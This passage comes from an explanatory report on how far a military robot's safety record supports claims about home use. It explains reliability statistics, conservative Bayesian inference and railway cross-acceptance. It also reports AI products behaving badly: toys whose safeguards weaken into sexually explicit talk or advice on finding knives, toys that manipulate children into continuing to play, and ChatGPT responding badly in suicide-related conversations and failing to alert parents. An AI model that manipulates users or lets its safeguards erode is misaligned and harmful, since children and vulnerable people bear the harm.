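A log that records only the date of each mission and whether anyone was hurt does not contain enough information to fill in the third column. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a much more detailed record for self-driving cars, in which each decision by the safety software is labelled with the software version and the conditions, such as a city junction on a dry day at 10 to 15 metres per second. Analysts can add such labels later if the video and sensor data still exist. The paper also shows that when a log omits the type of failure, an assessor who makes cautious assumptions about the gap can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. The robot's log should therefore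 record needless stops separately from failures to notice a person.

No list of household situations will be complete. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) argues that homes are so cluttered and changeable that robots will keep meeting unfamiliar objects and interactions. It says robots should respect specified safety requirements even in unforeseen situations, including when they can't finish the task. The table should therefore have a row for everything else. The company can estimate how common these situations are from the share of time in trial homes that fits none of the other categories.

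If the log has no data for a situation, the company should leave that rate blank rather than use the army's average of 0.0000235, which comes almost entirely from hours on open ground. The company can run tests to obtain the missing rate or keep the robot out of the situation, perhaps by confining it to a floor without stairs. Until then, it should limit its safety claim to the situations for which it has evidence.

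## Comparing the cost of errors and the number of uses

The company might reasonably reply that it can accept some gaps in its evidence because a home robot's mistakes are cheap. Suppose customers in the invented example will tolerate an average of one cent of damage per hour of use. The robot can then fail once in 2,000 hours if each harmful failure costs €20, but only once in 100 million hours if each costs €1 million.

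A log of 10,000 hours in houses without a harmful failure would be good evidence that the robot meets the looser limit. At one failure per 2,000 hours, we would expect five failures in that time, and the chance of seeing none is less than 1%. The same log would be almost worthless as evidence for the stricter limit, because even a robot that failed a thousand times more often than that limit allows would have about a 90% chance of a clean log.

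The maker of a light, slow vacuum cleaner that can only scuff the furniture doesn't need the evidence that an aircraft maker needs, and demanding it would be wasteful. But a seller who says that failures at home do little harm may be thinking of only one kind of error or forgetting how many errors there will be, and some failures at home do serious harm.

### Misses and false alarms

A detector can miss a danger or raise a false alarm, and the two errors rarely cost the same. Let p be the probability that the danger is present, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Sounding the alarm costs (1 − p)F on average, because the alarm is false with probability 1 − p. Staying silent costs pM. The alarm is the better choice when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

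p > F/(F + M).

The rule assumes that correct decisions cost nothing and that the detector estimates p accurately.

Suppose that missing a mine does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm. The detector should then sound whenever the probability of a mine exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. For a home alarm whose misses do only ten times as much harm as its false alarms, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. Both ratios are invented.

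A mine detector with the lower threshold may well miss no mines, and its maker can truthfully advertise that. But when it sounds at a probability of just over 0.1%, there is no mine about 999 times in 1,000. Soldiers clearing a path will accept this because a false alarm only means some careful digging. A family woken every night by a home alarm with the same threshold will switch it off, and it will then detect nothing.

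The maker can raise the threshold to 9% for the home, but the home version will then stay silent in every case between 0.1% and 9%, where the army's version would have sounded. Some of the mines the army found may have been cases like these. The army's record of missing nothing therefore applies to the 0.1% threshold, which the home version doesn't use.

Rare dangers make false alarms harder to avoid. OpenAI faces this problem when it looks for ChatGPT conversations in which a user may be in danger. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. As an invented example, suppose a test detects 99% of the sick and wrongly flags 1% of the healthy. Among a million people, it would find 99 of the 100 who are sick and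 flag 9,999 healthy people.

The right alert threshold depends on the task, and a task at home can need one as low as a mine detector's. If a chatbot is supposed to alert parents when a teenager seems suicidal, a missed alert can lead to a death. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report of such failures. False alerts can also do harm, because a teenager who learns that the chatbot has told their parents something untrue may stop confiding in anyone.

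### How small losses add up

All the figures in this table are invented. In the example, the different mix of situations at home makes harmful failures 14 times as frequent as in the army, or 0.000327 per hour. Removing the soldier multiplies that by 20, to about 0.0065 per hour, if soldiers caught the same share of failures in every situation.

| | The army's 10,000 missions | One year of home use |
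|---|---|---|
| Hours of use | 10,000 | 36.5 million |
| Expected harmful failures per hour | 0.0000235 | 0.0065 |
| Expected harmful failures in total | 0.235 | about 239,000 |
| Cost of each failure | €1 million | €20 |
| Expected total cost | €235,000 | about €4.8 million |

The expected harm from an hour of home use is about €0.13, compared with €23.50 for an hour of army use. But there are 3,650 times as many hours of home use, so its total expected harm is about 20 times as high.

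The robot may still be worth buying. Each household would have a breakage about every five months and lose about €48 a year, which many people would accept in return for clean floors. The total matters more to the company, because it could prevent much of the damage with a single improvement. If a new protection caught failures as well as the soldiers did, the total annual cost would fall to about €239,000, so the company could spend millions developing it and still leave its customers better off.

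The estimate depends heavily on the share of would-be failures that the soldiers caught near untrained people. Suppose they still caught 95% on open ground and in doorways. If they caught only 50% near untrained people, the home robots would cause about 42,000 harmful failures a year. If they caught 99%, the number would be about 1.1 million.

An average of €20 can also hide a few very serious failures. If one failure in 50,000 caused an injury costing €1 million, there would be four or five such injuries a year and the total cost would double. A company that tested 100 robots for a year would expect about 239 harmful failures, probably all as minor as broken crockery.

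The calculation adds up failures as if they happened one house at a time. Software can also fail in every house at once, because all the robots run the same version or depend on the same server. No single household's experience would show how much damage such a failure could do.

### Chatbots and people in crisis

Some consumer products can contribute to a death. On 27 October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* applied these shares to the roughly 800 million people then using ChatGPT each week, which gives about 1.2 million people in the first group and 560,000 in the second.

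The number of users has grown since. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) estimated, based on 900 million users, that 1.35 million people showed signs of suicidal intent. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) put weekly users at more than one billion. At the same rate, at least 1.5 million people would now show such signs, but OpenAI warned in 2025 that its estimates could change materially as its methods and users changed.

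These figures are counts of people in distress who use the product, not failure rates, and some of those people may have got help they would not have looked for elsewhere. In an operational profile, the figures would give the share of use that occurs in one dangerous situation. To estimate the harm, we would also need to know how often ChatGPT responds badly in that situation and how often a bad response makes things worse.

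In OpenAI's tests on more than 1,000 conversations about self-harm and suicide, a new version of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult conversations, so the remaining 9% overstates the error rate in ordinary use. The clinicians who rated the responses agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time, so what counts as an error is also partly a matter of opinion.

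Newer models have done better. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarises an October 2026 *Wall Street Journal* investigation, reports OpenAI's results from long simulated conversations about self-harm. About 99% of the newer models' responses followed the company's safety policies, compared with 86% for an earlier model. Independent researchers have also found improvements. But a long conversation contains many responses, so more than 1% of conversations could include a failure. If failures occurred at random, a conversation with 50 responses would have about a 40% chance of containing at least one. Failures probably cluster in particular conversations, which would make the share of affected conversations smaller.

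How often a bad response leads to harm is much harder to establish. The *Journal* linked at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting to extended ChatGPT conversations in 2025, and counted at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired. As Digital Trends points out, these links don't by themselves show that the chatbot caused the deaths. Someone who was already suicidal might have died even without talking to a chatbot.

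A case that NPR investigated shows how little supervision a consumer chatbot can have. Sophie Rottenberg, 29, died by suicide in February 2025. For months she had confided in a ChatGPT persona that acted as a therapist, in exchanges that run to nearly 1,800 pages. Her parents, her best friend and her human therapist did not know how ill she was. NPR's account doesn't establish that a different chatbot would have saved her. But soldiers supervising a robot can see when it is getting into trouble, whereas nobody close to Rottenberg could see these conversations.

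A military analyst might ask the same model thousands of questions about supply routes without ever telling it that they wanted to die.

### Toys with chatbots inside

AI toys are a clear example of a product moving to users it was not designed for. The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tests toys every year. Its 2025 report, *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), found that AI toys could have disturbing conversations. Kumma, a teddy bear, talked about sexual matters and explained how to find and light matches. OPB's *Consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025) reports that OpenAI then suspended the bear's maker, FoloToy, for violating its policies.

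The group tested seven AI toys for its 2026 report. Cross said in KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* that the chatbots inside such toys are designed for adults, and that some toy makers have not added strong enough safeguards. Two toys sold for children as young as three at first treated the user as a child but later became sexually explicit. The Alilo Smart AI Bunny's safeguards began to weaken after about 20 minutes, and the GoLabs AI Panda's after 30 to 40. According to ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk*, the panda also gave a 10-point list of places to find knives at home.

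A ten-minute test would have missed this problem in both toys, and so would a record of short conversations, however many it included. Switching the panda off and on did not restore its safeguards, because it kept earlier conversations in memory. A small child could therefore pick up a toy whose safeguards an older brother had already weakened.

These tests show what the toys can do, but not how often they do it. The researchers were adults who kept asking questions to get past the safeguards, and they tested only seven products. None of the published accounts shows that a toy's advice led a child to a knife. Some toys, including Kumma, have improved. Still, a three-year-old can't judge whether a suggestion is dangerous, so a maker needs good evidence that such failures are very rare.

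### A vacuum cleaner with a drone maker's record

The Chinese drone maker DJI launched a robot vacuum called the Romo in 2025. Shenzhen Government Online reported that the Romo used sensing and route-planning technology that DJI had first refined on drones. A company spokesperson said that floors differ from the air but the core principle is the same. TechRadar's *DJI’s first robot vacuum launches in Europe* explicitly argued from the difficulty of the tasks, saying that a playing card is probably easier to avoid than a small bird in flight.

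DJI's claim concerned its drones in general, not a military record, but it has the same form as the argument for battle-tested robots. The claim may be correct about obstacles, but the Romo's best-known failure was a security failure. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer who wanted to steer his Romo with a game controller, extracted the digital key that proved he owned it. DJI's servers accepted the key for nearly 7,000 robots in 24 countries, so he could watch through their cameras, switch on their microphones and compile floor plans of strangers' homes.

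Azdoufal reported the flaw instead of exploiting it, so there may have been no victims. But one server mistake had exposed thousands of households at once, even those whose robots had never had a collision. Flight hours, however many, would not have tested whether the server correctly distinguished between vacuum cleaner owners.

He later found a similar problem at another company, Energize Lab. According to TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026), he could access 13 million conversations from what appeared to be every robot the company had in use. That is an average of about 190 conversations per robot.

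Military-style robots can have security flaws too. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) lists a flaw that let strangers hijack a military-style robot dog and another that let them control people's vacuum cleaners. It describes the practical risk to most British households as small. A military security review might well have caught a flaw like the Romo's if it had covered the servers that the home product uses. The company with the hypothetical robot would need to show that its review covered those servers.

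### Harms that a military log never counts

A military log can leave out a harm because the army doesn't consider it one. A reconnaissance robot that sends live video from inside a building is doing its job, but a consumer robot that sends the same video from a bedroom has seriously failed. If the army's log doesn't record losses of privacy, their absence from the log is no evidence that the robot will protect privacy in a home.

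Emotional dependence is another example. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The company is concerned about attachment that comes at the expense of people's relationships, well-being or obligations. An army that introduces a chatbot for paperwork would probably treat heavy use as a sign of success and wouldn't ask whether soldiers had stopped talking to their friends.

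A consumer product can also manipulate people to keep them using it. In the toy tests, researchers found behaviour that Denver7's *Are AI toys safe for kids?* describes as "clingy", in which a toy tries to keep a child playing when the child wants to leave. A toy company might profit from this, at least for a while, but an army has no similar reason to want a bomb-disposal robot that pressures its operator to keep using it.

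Protection against one of these harms can make another worse. A remote operator could replace some of the supervision that a robot loses when it moves from the army to a home, but would also reduce the household's privacy. Mondaq's *Humanoid Robots In The Home*, an article by a product-liability lawyer, reports that the NEO, a household robot from 1X Technologies, does about 60–70% of its work on its own. A person in California wearing a virtual-reality headset helps with the rest and can see into the buyer's home. This may well prevent accidents, but because of the loss of privacy, the company can't simply count a human supervisor as an improvement in safety, as an army could.

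### Who bears the risk, and did they agree to it?

Soldiers near an army's robot bear some of the risk, but the robot also protects them by going into danger in their place. They did not necessarily all agree to the risk. Conscripts have little choice, and civilians near the front have even less.

The buyer of a home robot chooses it and gets a clean floor, but the buyer's toddler, a visiting grandparent and a paid cleaner bear some of the risk without having chosen it. In the invented example, the company earns money from 100,000 sales while the households pay for the broken crockery, unless the company has to compensate them.

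Even the buyer's agreement may mean little if they don't know what they are buying. Cross warns that some packaging hides a toy's chatbot behind phrases such as "emotional friend". The lawyer writing for Mondaq asks whether NEO's buyers get an adequate warning about the remote operator. Romo owners could hardly have agreed to let a stranger access their cameras, since DJI itself had not intended to allow it.

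Requiring everyone's consent to every risk would be unreasonable. Parents have to accept many risks on behalf of their children, such as boiling a kettle with a toddler in the house. California has taken one such decision away from parents by banning toys that contain companion chatbots for four years, even if the maker adds filters or parental controls. For most products, a more modest rule would be to require stronger evidence of safety where the people at risk can't refuse.

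Totals in euros can hide this difference. If one in 50,000 of the invented robot's failures caused a €1 million injury, injuries would cost an average of €48 per household per year, the same as broken crockery. But a buyer who can reasonably accept the loss of their own crockery can't accept an injury on behalf of a neighbour's child. The company should therefore set a separate limit for injuries and show that the robot meets it, even if the robot rarely breaks crockery.

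## Calculating what the old record is worth in the new setting

A limit on injuries is useful only if the company can show that its robot meets it, and so far its main evidence is 10,000 army missions with no harmful failure. Statisticians can use this record to estimate the risk of harmful failure on army missions. Working out how well that estimate applies in another setting is harder, but there are methods for that too.

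### The rule of three

Suppose every mission has the same probability p of a harmful failure, and no mission affects another. The probability that n missions in a row all go well is (1 − p)^n. By convention, we rule out any p that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value left satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

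p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. For 10,000 one-hour missions, it gives an upper limit of 0.0003 harmful failures per hour. The true rate may be much lower. In the invented table of three situations, for example, the army's rate was about 13 times lower than this limit. But a robot with a rate of 0.0003 would have had a 5% chance of producing the same log, so we can't rule out that rate from the log.

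Suppose, generously, that the robot does as much harm per hour at home as in the army. At 0.0003 harmful failures per hour, the home fleet would have about 11,000 in its first year, over 36.5 million hours of use. The army would have had to run about 110 million missions to lower the limit to one failure a year across the whole fleet.

### Even odds of another 10,000 hours

A Bayesian calculation starts with a prior, a probability distribution describing an assessor's beliefs about the failure rate before seeing the record. The assessor then uses the record to revise how likely each rate is. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out the case where the assessor starts with no information, which roughly means treating every failure rate as equally likely.

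After T hours without a failure, a rate λ keeps a weight of e^(−λT), because that is the chance that a system with that rate would have lasted so long. Added up over all possible rates, these weights come to 1/T. The chance that a system which has survived T hours will survive another t is therefore 1/(T + t) divided by 1/T, or

T/(T + t).

When t equals T, this is one half, so a system that has run for 10,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running for another 10,000 without one. But the home fleet runs for a combined 100,000 hours a day. If those hours are spread evenly over the day, and the home is no more difficult than the field, the chances are as follows.

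| Time since launch | Hours of use by the fleet | Chance of no harmful failure so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 hours | 10,000 | 50% |
| One day | 100,000 | 9% |
| One week | 700,000 | 1.4% |
| One year | 36.5 million | 0.03% |

The company can fairly object that its assessor is not completely ignorant, since competent engineers designed the robot and tested it before the army got it. A more favourable prior would improve all these figures, but the assessor would have to justify it, and the conclusion would then depend less on the record. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of someone who wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours but can test it for only a thousand. That person essentially has to believe, before the test begins, that the system will run for a million hours.

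### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

The requirements that troubled Littlewood and Strigini were far stricter than most household products need. Civil aviation requires less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. A maker of 100,000 robots also has reason to care about small failure rates, because they add up across many units.

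Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so one copy would need more than a million years of testing to produce one expected failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Speeding up the test helps if a system receives an input only once a day or once a month, but it doesn't help much with flight controls, which may receive ten or more inputs a second. A moving robot is probably more like flight controls in this respect.

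They call a failure rate between one in 1,000 and one in 10 million per hour "moderate reliability", and any lower rate "ultrareliability". Under the previous section's limits, moderate reliability is enough for a robot whose failures only break crockery, but a failure that costs €1 million can be allowed only once in 100 million hours, which requires ultrareliability. By the rule of three, showing this directly would take 300 million hours without such a failure, or more than eight years of use by the entire home fleet.

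Fixing faults as they appear doesn't avoid the problem, because the remaining faults tend to be rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. The army's 10,000 hours would almost certainly miss any particular such fault, but the home fleet would run into it about once every 14 months.

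In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that computers have become fast enough since the 1990s to make very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that marks the results can recognise a failure. They also deny having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence, but they still think some requirements lie beyond it. If society wants a system with such requirements anyway, they would rather it decide openly what risk is acceptable than rely on a technical argument stretched beyond what it can prove.

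### Conservative Bayesian inference

An ordinary Bayesian assessment needs a complete prior, so the assessor must say how probable each possible failure rate is for the robot, such as once in 10,000 hours or once in 12,000. Nobody has evidence for that much detail, so people often choose a curve that makes the mathematics easy, which may make the assessment more optimistic than anyone intended.

Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by asking only for beliefs that the assessor can defend. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, made an early case for treating an expert's doubt in this formal way. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, describe the method in five steps:

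1. Choose the claim, such as "this system fails at most once in 1,000 uses".
2. Choose a formula for how likely the observed record would be at each failure rate.
3. Write the defensible beliefs as short mathematical statements.
4. Consider every prior that agrees with those statements.
5. Find the prior that gives the claim the least support, and report that result.

Suppose an assessor wants to claim that a system fails at most once in 1,000 uses, and is 80% confident that it does better still and fails at most once in 10,000. The worst prior puts the whole 80% at exactly one in 10,000, the highest rate that still counts as good. It puts the other 20% just above one in 1,000, where a system fails to meet the claim but is hardest to catch. After n uses without failure, the confidence in the claim is at least

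0.8 × 0.9999^n / (0.8 × 0.9999^n + 0.2 × 0.999^n).

This comes to 83% after 200 uses, 91% after 1,000 and more than 99.99% after 10,000. So if the army had wanted no more than one harmful failure in 1,000 missions, the company's log would be excellent evidence that the system met that standard. But the same standard would allow up to 36,500 harmful failures a year in the home fleet.

The result is cautious only relative to the beliefs the assessor starts with. If the assessor has no good reason for the 80%, the method won't correct it. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, also stress that the worst prior for one claim or set of observations may not be the worst for another.

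One possible reason is the maker's history. If a company's last n products all met their targets, and we knew nothing else, Littlewood and Strigini would put the chance that the next one does at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Three successes out of three would give the assessor's 80%, but only if the new product resembles the old ones and someone established that all three met the target. Military origin is a poor reason for high confidence. Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because protection from the enemy calls for sophisticated technology, which conflicts with the simple, conservative designs needed to protect against the system's own faults.

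### Carrying a record into a second setting

Engineers have long used the failure history of old mechanical systems to assess their replacements. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) extended this to software in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) notes that the same approach applies when the same system moves to a new environment. In both cases, the assessor adds a no-worse-than belief, a stated confidence that the system fails no more often in the new situation than in the old one.

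Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues applied this to the self-driving car that moves from autumn and winter to spring and summer. Their example uses these inputs:

- The claim is that the car fails in at most one in 1,000 summer scenarios.
- For each season separately, the assessor is 80% confident that the car fails in at most one in 10,000 scenarios.
- The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter.

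They report that, with 200 failure-free summer scenarios, adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises the guaranteed confidence from 84.4% to about 89.9%. The benefit levels off as the winter record grows. They estimate that 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones, so an old scenario is worth about an eighth of a new one, even with the same car in the same city.

These figures are best treated as an illustration. The paper is short and omits the proof of its theorem, referring readers to earlier papers for a similar proof. Its printed results also don't quite follow from its stated inputs. With no winter evidence and 200 summer scenarios, the formula for a single setting gives 82.7%, but the paper prints 84.4%. The 90% is also a judgment, because the paper has no formula for converting the lower share of adverse scenarios in summer into a level of confidence.

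### How a longer record can lower confidence

The levelling off has a surprising sequel, which the example doesn't show because it stops at 1,000 winter scenarios. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, had already found that under this kind of no-worse-than belief, a longer clean record in the old setting can eventually reduce confidence in the new one. They traced the effect to a worst-case prior that consists of just four possibilities. With the inputs of the car example, it looks like this:

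| Prior belief | Failure rate in the old setting | Failure rate in the new setting |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | Always fails | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | Just over 1 in 1,000 | Just over 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | Never fails | Just over 1 in 1,000 |

These possibilities are consistent with everything the assessor said. In each setting, the probabilities of the rates of one in 10,000 or better add up to 80%, and the new setting is no worse than the old one in every row but the last. The claim about the new setting is true in the first two rows, so confidence in it before any evidence is 80%. The following results assume no evidence from the new setting.

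| Failure-free uses in the old setting | Guaranteed confidence in the new setting |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% |
| 1 | 77.8% |
| 1,000 | 82.2% |
| 2,200 | 83.5% |
| 10,000 | 72.0% |
| 30,000 | 25.8% |

The first success lowers confidence slightly because it rules out a system that always fails in the old setting but would have been acceptable in the new one. Further successes make the third row less likely, so confidence recovers. But a very long clean record also makes the first row less likely, because even a system that fails once in 10,000 uses should have failed by then. That leaves a system that never fails in the old setting but fails too often in the new one.

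That is a real possibility for the home robot, which may have a perfect record because the army seldom used it near people. Still, few engineers who say "no worse" would accept that 10,000 successes are weaker evidence for their product than 2,200. A company could get a better result by hiding three-quarters of its log, which suggests that the plain "no worse" belief doesn't express what those engineers mean.

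Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues propose a stronger belief, which they call unconditional improvement. The assessor is 90% confident that the new situation is no worse than the old one, whatever the old one's true failure rate. This is often reasonable when engineers add an independent safety monitor to an existing system, since the monitor can prevent some failures and should rarely cause any. It would be hard to justify for a robot that has lost its supervisor.

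With this stronger belief, a longer clean record never lowers confidence. But without evidence from the new setting, the guaranteed confidence can't rise above the 90% that the assessor put into the belief. The remaining 10% is doubt about the move, which no number of army missions can reduce.

### What is left when the home may be worse

The home robot doesn't meet the conditions of the car example. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues keep the car fixed and change only the season, leaving changes to the system for future work. The company has changed the surroundings, moved its software into a different robot, and removed the soldier.

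The 90% is also hard to defend. An old setting can justify a no-worse-than belief if it was more demanding. According to Salako and colleagues, this requires that each kind of situation be the same in both settings, and that the kinds in which the system fails most often were more common in the old one. The home robot meets neither condition, because it spends far more of its time near untrained people than the army's robot did, and those people now include toddlers. The heat and dust that the army's robot faced don't make up for this. Littlewood and Strigini accept that engineers can make a physical system safer by designing it for more stress than it will meet, but say that software normally has no identifiable stress factor that would support such an argument.

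In the car example, with the other inputs unchanged and no evidence from the new setting, 1,000 old successes raise the guaranteed confidence above its initial 80% only if the assessor is at least 87.5% confident that the new setting is no worse. If the assessor can't justify that much confidence, the record adds nothing to the guaranteed confidence, and the company can rely only on what it can justify on other grounds.

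The company could still use a weaker link that only limits how much worse the home can be. In the earlier calculations, the different mix of situations multiplied the army's rate by at most 30, and losing the soldiers, who caught 95% of would-be failures, multiplied it by another 20. The home rate is then at most 600 times the army's. Multiplying the rule-of-three limit of 0.0003 by 600 gives a limit of 0.18 harmful failures per hour, or about one every five and a half hours.

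By the same rule, about 17 hours in houses without a harmful failure would support this limit directly. Seventeen home robots would collect those hours in a day. If the soldiers caught only half of the would-be failures, the army's log would be worth about 170 hours at home. If they caught 99%, it would be worth a little over three. These figures still overstate the log's value, because the limit of 30 doesn't account for the toddler on the stairs.

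### When the log itself is imperfect

These calculations all treat the 10,000 missions as independent. If the army instead drove each of 100 routes 100 times and always got the same result on the same route, the log would contain only 100 independent trials. The upper limit would then rise from 0.03% to about 3% per mission. Real missions are probably somewhere in between, since weather and obstacles change even on a familiar route.

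In their 2026 work on self-driving cars, Salako and Muhammad calculated what happens to an assessor's confidence if the assessor has some doubt about independence. Confidence rises at first as the clean record grows, but then falls towards zero. A long run of successes might mean the software is good, or that the car met a long stretch of easy conditions, and the second explanation becomes harder to dismiss as the run gets longer. The fall comes later if the assessor has less doubt.

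They also examined logs in which missed dangers and false alarms aren't distinguished. If there are no failures, this makes no difference to the amount of evidence needed. After even one failure, it can matter enormously. Suppose the assessor believes a good system might make only false alarms and never miss a danger. If the one failure is a miss, it rules out that kind of good system, and in the worst case no number of further successes restores the lost confidence. An assessor who knows only that "a failure" occurred would calculate that a finite number of successes is enough, and might approve the system.

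The number stays finite if the assessor holds a stronger belief, that even a good system makes both kinds of error at least occasionally. But in one of their examples it is still about a thousand times as high as for an assessor who doesn't know the type of failure. If the five injuries imagined earlier among the army's missing missions turned out to be real, the company would have to redo the calculation and include the type of each failure.

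### All of the record, none of it, or part of it

IEC 61508, a widely used standard for the safety of electronic systems, accepts past operation as evidence only if both the system and its conditions of use are identical. Salako and colleagues call this "too Draconian". A small change can ruin a system's reliability, but it rarely does, so discarding the whole record wastes relevant evidence. This matters most for systems that need very low failure rates, because their makers never have enough direct evidence. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) make a related argument about self-driving cars. Road testing alone would take an infeasible number of miles, so they want assessors to also use what they knew about the design before the tests.

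Other engineers distrust such calculations altogether. In a 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini describe respected practitioners who think that nobody can put a meaningful probability on design faults, and that trying wastes money and invites self-delusion. The two reply that people who disagree about which safety practices work best are already disagreeing about how likely accidents are, so they may as well do so openly. Even IEC 61508 offers a statistical method for judging existing software, although *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that this part of the standard is informative, not binding.

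Partial reuse makes sense for a car that keeps its software and drives through the same streets in better weather, because starting from zero every spring would be wasteful. The calculation is also useful because it requires the assessor to state how confident they are in the link between the two settings. But that confidence has to come from comparing them, and the assessor should write it down before calculating the result. Otherwise, a company that needs 87.5% confidence will be tempted to find reasons for 90%.

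The sceptics are nearly right about the home robot's behaviour around people, because 10,000 missions are worth only a few hours of evidence there. They would be wrong about its sealed circuit board, since an engineer could defend high confidence that a living room is no harder on it than a desert. The company should calculate the record's worth separately for each part of its claim, because combining the evidence into a single figure for the whole robot would hide how little is known about its behaviour around children.

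## What regulators accept from another country, sector or use

When a railway buys signalling from abroad or a carmaker reuses an existing part, someone must decide how much the earlier approval or record counts. Several industries have written rules for this decision, which differ in what evidence a company must provide and how much new work it may skip.

| Route | What the company brings | What must match | What it saves |
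|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-acceptance (European railways) | An approval from another railway, or a long service record | The product and its setting, apart from differences the company has analysed | Repeating the work behind the first approval |
| Proven in use (cars and industrial equipment) | Hours of operation and a count of failures | The product and its conditions of use, again apart from analysed differences | Part of the development evidence |
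| Substantial equivalence (US medical devices) | An older device that is legally on sale | The intended use, and either the technology or the level of safety | Usually, a clinical trial |
| Restricted category (US aircraft) | Acceptance by the US armed forces | The aircraft, apart from approved modifications | Proof that it meets ordinary civil design standards |

Only the last of these routes starts from military service, and it comes with limits on where the aircraft may fly.

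### Cross-acceptance on the railways

Railway engineers use the term "cross-acceptance" when a safety authority accepts a signalling product partly because another authority has already approved it. They call the domain the product comes from its "native" setting. *Principles of Cross Acceptance in Mission Critical Systems* (Hessami, 2003) proposed seven principles for cross-acceptance because no standard at the time explained how to do it. The paper described cross-acceptance as the fastest route to using a product in a new setting. *Railway applications* (CENELEC, 2007), a guide from the European committee for electrical standards, repeats that description almost word for word.

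Abbott Risk Consulting's railway safety handbook, *iESM Volume 2 Issue 1.4* (2022), lists the guide's seven steps. The second column applies them to the invented robot.

| Step | For the home robot |
|---|---|
| 1. Establish a credible case for the original use | Show that the army's robot met limits on harm at least as strict as those for a home |
| 2. Specify the new setting and use | An hour a day, unsupervised, in houses with stairs, pets and small children |
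| 3. Identify the key differences | A different body, no soldier, and far more time near people |
| 4. Specify adaptations to deal with them | For example, wire a drop sensor straight to the motors |
| 5. Assess the risks that the differences create | Work out how often the robot would fall or hit someone |
| 6. Make a credible case that the adaptations control those risks | Show that the drop sensor works on real staircases |
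| 7. Write the cross-acceptance case | Set all of this out so that an assessor can check it |

According to Abbott Risk Consulting, an authority must first have accepted the original product under criteria at least as strict as those in the new setting. The company may fail this step, because an army may reasonably accept a less reliable machine than a family should. A long service record can replace a missing formal approval if it shows statistically that the product met the criteria. The 10,000-hour log could show this only for a lax limit, such as one on broken crockery.

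For the third step, the handbook lists differences in construction, functions, software, the systems the product connects to, operation and maintenance, conditions such as temperature and humidity, and patterns of usage. Sellers who call a robot "battle-tested" usually mention only temperature and dust. The company then has to show that none of these differences makes the risk unacceptable, which generally means showing that they don't increase it. In countries whose law requires every reasonably practicable precaution, the company must also take any reasonable opportunity the differences offer to make the product safer.

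In return, the company can use the old approval directly as evidence and needs new technical evidence only about the differences. This can save a lot of work when a signalling computer moves to a similar railway, but Abbott Risk Consulting warns that finding and analysing the differences sometimes takes more effort than starting afresh. The firm also gives two warnings that apply to the home robot. It generally advises against cross-acceptance unless the differences are small, and it considers cross-acceptance impossible without accurate information about how the original product was used.

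### One product, many installations

The current European standard for railway signalling, BSI's *Railway Application* (2026), the British edition of EN 50129:2026, allows cross-acceptance only for generic products and generic applications. A generic product is a component with known functions and performance under stated conditions, such as a signalling computer. A generic application is a type of system that engineers can set up for many sites. A specific application is a single installation with its own track layout, and approval for one station can't simply serve as approval for another.

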